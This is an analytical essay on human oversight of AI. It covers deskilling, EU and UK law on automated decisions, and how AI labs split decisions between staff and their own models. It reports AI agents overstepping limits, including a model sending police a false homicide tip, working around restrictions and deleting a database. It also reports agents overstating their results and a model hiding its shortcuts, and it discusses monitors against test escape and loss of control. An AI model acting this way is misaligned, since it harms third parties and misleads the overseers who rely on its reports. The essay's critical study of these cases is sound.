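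What people practise matters as well. In simulator tests that Gan and Gan cite, pilots who relied on automation had retained their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Similarly, the clerks will probably remember how to enter a refund long after they have lost the ability to judge a doubtful repair letter. They should therefore practise on whole files, mostly difficult ones.

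Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI. If each of the branch's five clerks worked this way for two hours a week, at four minutes a claim, together they would decide 150 claims. At $30 an hour, this would cost $300 a week, or about $15,600 a year, though difficult claims would take longer. The clerks would decide before seeing the agent's answer, and a colleague would examine any disagreement before the customer hears anything. This would give the clerks the feedback that Bainbridge considers essential and protect customers from mistakes by clerks who are out of practice.

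Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. This may have limited benefit, since the doctors in the Polish study were already doing some colonoscopies with AI and others without, and their unassisted detection still fell. Rotating people between jobs may do more for the team's shared knowledge, because at least two people then know how each job works, but work slows whenever someone changes jobs.

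Apprenticeship is expensive, but unlike the other measures it produces new experts. A junior could decide a claim first, then ask the agent for its reasons where its decision differs, and discuss the hard cases with a senior clerk. Five hours a week of the senior clerk's time costs $7,800 a year, on top of the junior's salary. The junior may then leave for a competitor that paid for none of the training. Firms acting alone will therefore tend to train too few people, which is an argument for sharing the cost across an industry.

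A manual-operation drill tests whether the whole desk can still work without the agent. If the branch switches the agent off for four hours, about 1,000 requests arrive and five clerks can settle 300 of them, so 700 customers wait longer. The branch also learns which logins have expired and whether anyone still knows whom to phone at the courier. A simulator would avoid these delays, but Bainbridge warns that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

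In a real breakdown, clerks can make up for some lost skill by questioning more decisions. In Gan and Gan's example, accepting false alarms in 20% of sound cases rather than 5% raises the share of errors that the organisation with the weakest reserve detects at the start of a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%. The refund desk would then delay one good decision in five, which customers would probably tolerate for a day or two.

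## What the law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties on human oversight for high-risk uses of AI. These include uses in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI with a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act doesn't list refunds as high-risk, so the retailer could let its refund clerks lose their skills without breaking it. But suppose the retailer opens a warehouse in Ireland and uses an AI system to rank 300 applicants for ten jobs, and a recruiter then decides whom to interview. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so the Act places duties on both the system's supplier and the retailer.

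### Five abilities under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do.

The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves oddly. A recruiter, for example, doesn't need to know how the model works, but she should know if it scores applicants with long career breaks unreliably.

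They must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest of the five requirements, because awareness does little by itself. In the survey of developers who use coding agents, those who had heard of the dangers were more likely than the others to approve actions without checking them closely.

The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. An applicant's score of 82 could mean an 82% chance of staying for a year, or a close resemblance to people the retailer hired before. A recruiter who confuses the two might reject good applicants for being unusual.

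The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it in a particular case. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. If the ranking system also sends rejection letters, stopping it should hold any letters not yet sent.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A system could therefore offer all five while its overseers miss most of its errors. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border control.

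### What the supplier builds and what the employer staffs

Under Article 14, the supplier has to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's side. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't prescribe particular features for a ranking system, but a sensible division could look like this:

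| Ability | What the supplier provides | What the employer arranges |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | A list of known weaknesses, and alerts for unusual results | A recruiter who knows the job and has trained on those weaknesses |
| Watch for automation bias | A setting that hides the ranking until the recruiter has noted her own view | Enough time to use that setting |
| Interpret | A plain statement of what the score predicts | Practice on past applications |
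| Override | A way to move any applicant up or down | Authority to do so without asking anyone |
| Stop | A control that halts the ranking and holds all letters | Staff who can sort applications by hand |

Human oversight depends on both the software's design and how the organisation uses it. An override button is useless if managers forbid staff to use it, and even a well-trained recruiter can't correct a ranking if the software has no way to change it.

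Article 26 also requires the retailer to follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If the retailer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it uses such a system on its own staff, it must first inform them and their representatives. But the Act leaves the employer free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time for reviewing an application. A recruiter with nine seconds for each would hardly have the "necessary support", but a regulator would have to make that case.

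These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Even after those dates, older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the supplier first sold its ranking system in the EU in 2026, the retailer could buy the same model in 2029 and neither would have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Suppliers update AI systems often, so how many stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

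The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Suppliers and employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### When a decision counts as automated

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits what the retailer can do with the ranking. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

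The word "solely" in Article 22 gives firms an incentive to add a person to the process, because they can then argue that the article no longer applies. The applicant may lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22 as a result. If the added person only clicks "confirm", the applicant is worse off than with no reviewer.

The EU Court of Justice made this argument harder to sustain in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked how the agency had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

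The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have escaped Article 22 because it didn't decide on loans, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

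The retailer's recruiter is in a similar position to the lender. Suppose she invites the 30 highest-ranked applicants and departs from the ranking only once or twice. If an outside supplier calculates the scores, the SCHUFA reasoning fits closely, and the supplier itself may be making automated decisions. If the retailer runs the system itself, it matters more whether the recruiter really takes part in the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that a token gesture doesn't count and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

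The Court didn't set a percentage, so her high rate of agreement is not decisive. What she did for each applicant is more revealing. She may have read the top 30 applications closely and interviewed all 30 applicants, but if she never opened the other 270, the system rejected those people by itself. The retailer would have a much better defence if its logs showed that she had read a good share of the low-ranked applications and sometimes invited one of those applicants.

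Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen automated recruitment decisions for its joint enforcement work in 2027. Fines can be large, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

The existing Article 22 still applies, but it may change. The European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025, which the campaign group EDRi (2026) criticised for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

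### Britain and California

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed firms to make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The retailer could therefore reject 270 applicants automatically in Britain if it gave them these safeguards. In Ireland, it would first need to qualify for one of the exceptions. It could argue that automatic rejection was necessary for entering into employment contracts, but that argument is hard to defend when a recruiter could read 300 applications in a few days.

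The British law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A recruiter who confirms a ranking without reading the applications would probably not be meaningfully involved.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as adopted, give businesses that already automate such decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. One exception to the opt-out is when people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision.

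The Californian rules are unusually precise about what a person must do for a decision not to count as automated. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulator dropped an earlier draft that would also have covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision. The rules would therefore probably not apply to the retailer if a recruiter reads every application, even if the ranking heavily influences her. The SCHUFA test could still apply, because it depends on how strongly the decision draws on the score.

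### What a regulator considers real oversight

In its 2025 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says it would presume that a decision is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions rather than retailers, and the paper doesn't offer a legal interpretation, but it is a useful guide to how a regulator thinks.

The paper emphasises that reviewers need time, authority, competence and protection from blame. How much time they need depends on the judgment involved, since checking that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver has broken the law. Targets can leave reviewers with too little time. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on benefits between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without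 proper review, partly because management rewarded volume.

People who oversee an algorithm must have the authority to overrule it in practice as well as in the rules. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to overrule it.

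Competence includes knowing the subject as well as the software. The EDPS recommends training people on real examples of the system's failures, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. But even competent reviewers may follow their employer's interests, so training the recruiter to recognise a biased ranking won't help much if she believes the retailer wants one. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from either a fair or an unfair AI system. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

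Protection from blame means that a reviewer shouldn't have to fear for her job when she overrules the system, and that the organisation shouldn't make her the scapegoat when the system fails. After a missed alert, for example, the EDPS would ask why the operator missed it and also why she had so many alerts to deal with.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person protects the system and the company behind it.

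In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure drivers paid attention. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars and disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

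The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The driver had a working brake and chose to watch a show, so she deserved some of the blame. But she was the only one to face criminal punishment, even though Uber had given her a job in which almost anyone's attention would eventually drift and had removed safeguards that might have made up for such lapses.

The recruiter could be in a similar position if the ranking turns out to disadvantage older applicants and her name is on every rejection. The AI Act puts its oversight duties on the supplier and the employer, not on her, but Articles 14 and 26 don't prevent the retailer from disciplining her. She would have some protection if a written rule required the retailer to review her workload, her screen and the ranking first whenever she missed an error.

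### Do oversight duties excuse bad systems?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. He also argues that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. It then has less need to show that the algorithm is accurate or fair, and responsibility shifts from the agency and its supplier to the official. The researcher Johannes Walter similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

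IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), its providers relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it, and some of its recommendations were unsafe.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review. The AI Act meets part of this demand. It has separate requirements for accuracy and data quality, and Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. But the Act doesn't require the retailer to show that its recruiter catches errors.

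One reply to Green is that a named person with real power gives those affected someone to appeal to. A rejected applicant can explain a career break to a recruiter, who can then change the decision. Reviewing appeals is also easier than approving every decision, because more of the cases contain mistakes and the people appealing can supply facts the system never had. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. If 30 of the people it wronged appeal, along with 60 people whose decisions were correct, a third of the appeals concern mistakes, compared with 1% of all decisions.

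This is a good argument for appeals, but a much weaker one for routine sign-off. It also leaves 70 mistakes uncorrected, because many people don't know that a decision was wrong or don't have the energy to challenge it. The AI Act does little to help applicants find the right person, since Article 26 requires the retailer to tell them about the system but not who oversees it.

People can also challenge a decision without going through a reviewer. Robodebt's reviewers didn't stop the scheme, but in November 2019 an Australian court declared one woman's debt unlawful after she sued. The safeguards the EDPS discusses include the ability to go to court.

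An individual appeal usually changes one decision but not the system. Employees may have more influence as a group. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover its introduction and design. They point to an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. They also want a planned EU law, the Quality Jobs Act, to guarantee independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. That would make it harder for the retailer to blame its recruiter or its supplier for a bad ranking.

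## How AI companies divide decisions between staff and their own models

The AI Act gives separate duties to the company that supplies an AI system and the employer that uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are both supplier and employer when their staff work with the company's own models. Those models also write most of the code, and do a growing share of the research, for the next models, so a mistake that staff overlook can become part of a system they later rely on.

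If the refund agent misreads the returns policy, the branch can correct it and pay the customers. But suppose an agent at an AI company writes the program that scores a new model's answers during training, and the program awards slightly too many points for confidence. The new model learns to sound surer than it should. Staff then use it to review code and summarise experiments, and its overconfident summaries make the original mistake harder to find. Google made a mistake of this general kind when it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, and the model afterwards mentioned fewer of its shortcuts.

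Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, raises the more serious possibility that misalignment (behaviour or aims that the developers didn't intend) could "compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control of them. It also considers the opposite outcome, in which well-behaved models find safety methods that researchers have missed. Neither outcome is inevitable, and each new model gives staff another chance to look for inherited faults, as long as a faulty model didn't write the tests.

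### Code that staff no longer write

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the vast majority of people he meets at leading labs now code entirely through AI and increasingly have it write the tests and check the code too. OpenAI has replaced most human approvals with an automated reviewer, which suggests a similar shift in checking.

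A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. But quantity matters a great deal to whoever has to check the code. If reviewing a colleague's changes took an hour a day in 2024, and review time grew in proportion to the amount of code, it would now take eight hours a day.

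Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. But the sample excludes every bug that people did catch, so it can't show how many of those the automated reviewer would miss if staff began to rely on it. The refund desk would first want to know the catch rate for human reviewers, which *When AI builds itself* also doesn't give.

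Anthropic's staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. This could be because Claude's work has improved or because staff check it less carefully. Anthropic cites rising success rates as evidence of improvement, which reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May, but a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. In September, Anthropic published a figure that comes closer to measuring who makes the decisions, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). An AI leads, rather than collaborates, when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).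 The 26% could still understate Claude's influence. In the farming cooperative trial, analysts thought of the recommendation as mostly their own even though the agent had influenced the choices behind it, and researchers could make the same mistake when they describe who led a project.

### One research project, step by step

Anthropic's staff still choose which research questions to work on, which might include how to make the next model flatter users less. The company says that, for now, people are better than its models at picking important problems, judging whether to believe a result and recognising when to give up on an approach.

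The team next has to design experiments, where the division of work between staff and models is changing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. In the flattery project, agents could likewise propose dozens of training methods while staff decide what counts as flattery.

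Design also involves many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

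Those were moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 others, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong in a share x of decisions, the model makes the better choice more than half the time when 0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5, which means x must be above 68%. Researchers presumably go wrong less often than that. So on these figures it makes sense to ask the model for a second opinion when a project is stuck, but not to let it make every choice.

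Models write most of the code and do much of the work of running it. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a small training program. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average. When an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours, saving days of work. But this kind of broad access also let the agent at PocketOS delete a database.

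Staff still decide what the results mean, but they may know less about how the results came about. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The remark is not a survey finding, but it describes losing knowledge that an overseer needs.

The last decision is whether to release the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats this as a matter for developers and the law. He says AI's risks depend partly on whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong". However, Anthropic's charts show that staff had internal access to Mythos Preview before its release, so a model can be writing code for its successor while people are still deciding whether to release the current one.

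### Finding a fix for a known failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far agents can improve a model's behaviour when success is easy to measure. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to bypass safeguards. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and received a score.

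The score was how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method closed. If a model gave honest answers in 40% of test cases before training and 91% afterwards, the method would have closed 51 of the 60 missing percentage points, or 85%. The researchers combined three to five such scores in a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent couldn't get a good result by fixing one kind of deception and ignoring the others.

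The best methods worked on all ten failures, even on tests the agents had never seen, and their gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers.

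This comparison favours the agents because they could see how their ideas performed and improve them repeatedly, while the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

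Choosing the tests is an important decision for staff to keep. When the agents had only one test to optimise, their methods didn't generalise. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference to their scores. On problems like these, an experienced researcher's time is probably better spent on the tests than on suggesting methods.

The experiment also had safeguards against cheating. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each program and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. Because it was the same model as the agents, it could have shared their blind spots. The operating system separately blocked access to the hidden test data. Like the refund desk's payment gateway, this block worked even if the models were wrong.

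### Choosing research and reporting on it

There is no such score for judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from luck.

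Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) reports that newer models did no better in a rerun, with two scoring near chance and one below it. Models had by then proved famous conjectures in mathematics, so being good at problems with checkable answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will share experts' judgment about research.

However, a model that agrees with experts can still be wrong, because experts can agree on a proposal that would have failed. The researchers looked for pairs on which people agreed because Anthropic had no better standard for such hard-to-verify judgments. A model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally have the better idea. To find out, someone would have to carry out both projects in many pairs. Until then, a company that lets a model choose its research has little evidence that the choices are good.

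*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test from the research group Epoch AI that covers a whole project, from idea to result. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they hadn't seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

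The agents' write-ups overstated these results, as the article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests. This exaggeration matters more than the low scores when a company divides decisions between staff and models. A research manager who reads 30 write-ups a week and reruns none of the experiments will direct people and computing power towards projects that didn't work. One human technique is a narrow basis for a forecast, and later models may well succeed. But an agent that succeeds more often can still exaggerate, and staff may check its work less.

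Chen and colleagues' procedure offers a partial remedy. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result and could not revise the description afterwards, and a separate program calculated the score. This left the agent little room to exaggerate. The procedure works only where a program can calculate a meaningful score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also points out that most tests of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, and presents two case studies in which agents fell short on broader questions.

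### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and got round restrictions on paid data. Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

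In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. As at PocketOS, the written rules didn't cover what the agent went on to do. A list of prohibited actions on the open internet will always be incomplete, because nobody can foresee every form on every page. Letting the model read pages but not send anything would have made the exercise safer but less realistic.

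Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it. This was on the Wednesday before the disclosure. Anthropic had set the model's task but didn't act for weeks. The website's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't run, had stopped the tip from being forwarded, so no investigator spent time on it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

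Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has also notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House, and begun modifying Claude's training. Cutting off access is more dependable than changing the training, because it doesn't rely on how the model interprets a task. Training may reduce how often a model works around restrictions, but Anthropic would need to restore some access, or simulate it convincingly, to test whether it did.

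Anthropic had already strengthened its controls after earlier incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This escalation is well designed, but it addresses a different failure from the one in Philadelphia, where the model was meant to use the internet and filled in a form on a page it had permission to visit.

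### What outsiders can check

Much of the evidence so far comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, including the share of research that AI leads and how well people oversee AI agents.

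By then, the evaluator METR had begun an assessment that shows how such access can work. From August to October it examined internal data and unreleased models' test scores and interviewed staff, according to a summary by Globaia. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, which contributed mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

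Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern if it also wants the field to slow down. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement is much better than a company's own summary, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations.

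ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts the company's faster pace with Amodei's calls to slow down. The two are less contradictory than they seem, because Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Accelerating now is consistent with that statement, but the statement also places no limit on the company while its competitors continue.

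### Commitments on auditors and capability

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

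As of 5 December, neither deadline has passed, so these are still promises. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is awkward. An auditor could begin by confirming that a safety team exists, but the public would learn more from knowing whether that team can stop a training run and how many planted errors it catches.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

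Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If that probability improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. More generally, perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next words. It is attractive as a common measure because it takes little computation and can still show improvement after models can pass an exam.

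Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A lab could stop improving its model's predictions to stay within the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the same model a much better researcher.

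Kaplan objects to the measure of capability being used, and a better measure might meet that objection. But even a perfect one wouldn't establish which safeguards are adequate or how well people can oversee a model. Two labs with equally capable models could differ greatly in what those models may do without approval, and in how quickly staff would notice a false tip to the police.

### Doubts among the staff

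Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Axios doesn't say how many employees hold these concerns, and worried staff may be more willing to talk to a reporter than their colleagues.

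The employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse of the models, but the companies could still use them to write code, run experiments and review the work of other agents. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

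A company worried about what a model might pass on to its successors needs an approval step before its own staff start using the model. At that point, people would have to decide which code the model may merge, which training data it may write and which systems it may reach. By the time the company decides on a public release, the model may already have spent months working on its successor.

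## From delegated tasks to the loss or preservation of human agency

An AI company that tests a model before its own staff may use it could fall behind one that doesn't. Firms that merely use AI face a similar pressure whenever they keep people in a decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this pressure could eventually cost humanity its influence over the economy, culture and government. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

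1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work and judgement.
2. Competition rewards organisations that replace both with AI.
3. Each replacement can be sensible on its own.
4. Replacements get harder to reverse as they accumulate.
5. People may therefore lose influence over their institutions without any AI seizing power.

### Institutions that need people

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people's implicit influence, which comes from institutions needing them, matters more. If the retailer told its refund clerks to refuse valid claims, some would object, some would quietly pay anyway and some would quit. The retailer has to take this into account as long as it needs clerks to run the desk. An agent that follows the order removes this check, even if the retailer only bought it to save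 time. Governments similarly depend on tax officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

Explicit influence might be enough by itself to preserve human agency. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Davidson adds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages.

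Kulveit and colleagues reply with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and paid everyone an income would have economic power over its citizens, who would have little over it. But Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, remained a democracy. The premise is therefore more convincing as a claim that democracy is easier to keep when the state needs its citizens' work than as a claim that democracy can't survive otherwise.

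### Competition and sensible decisions

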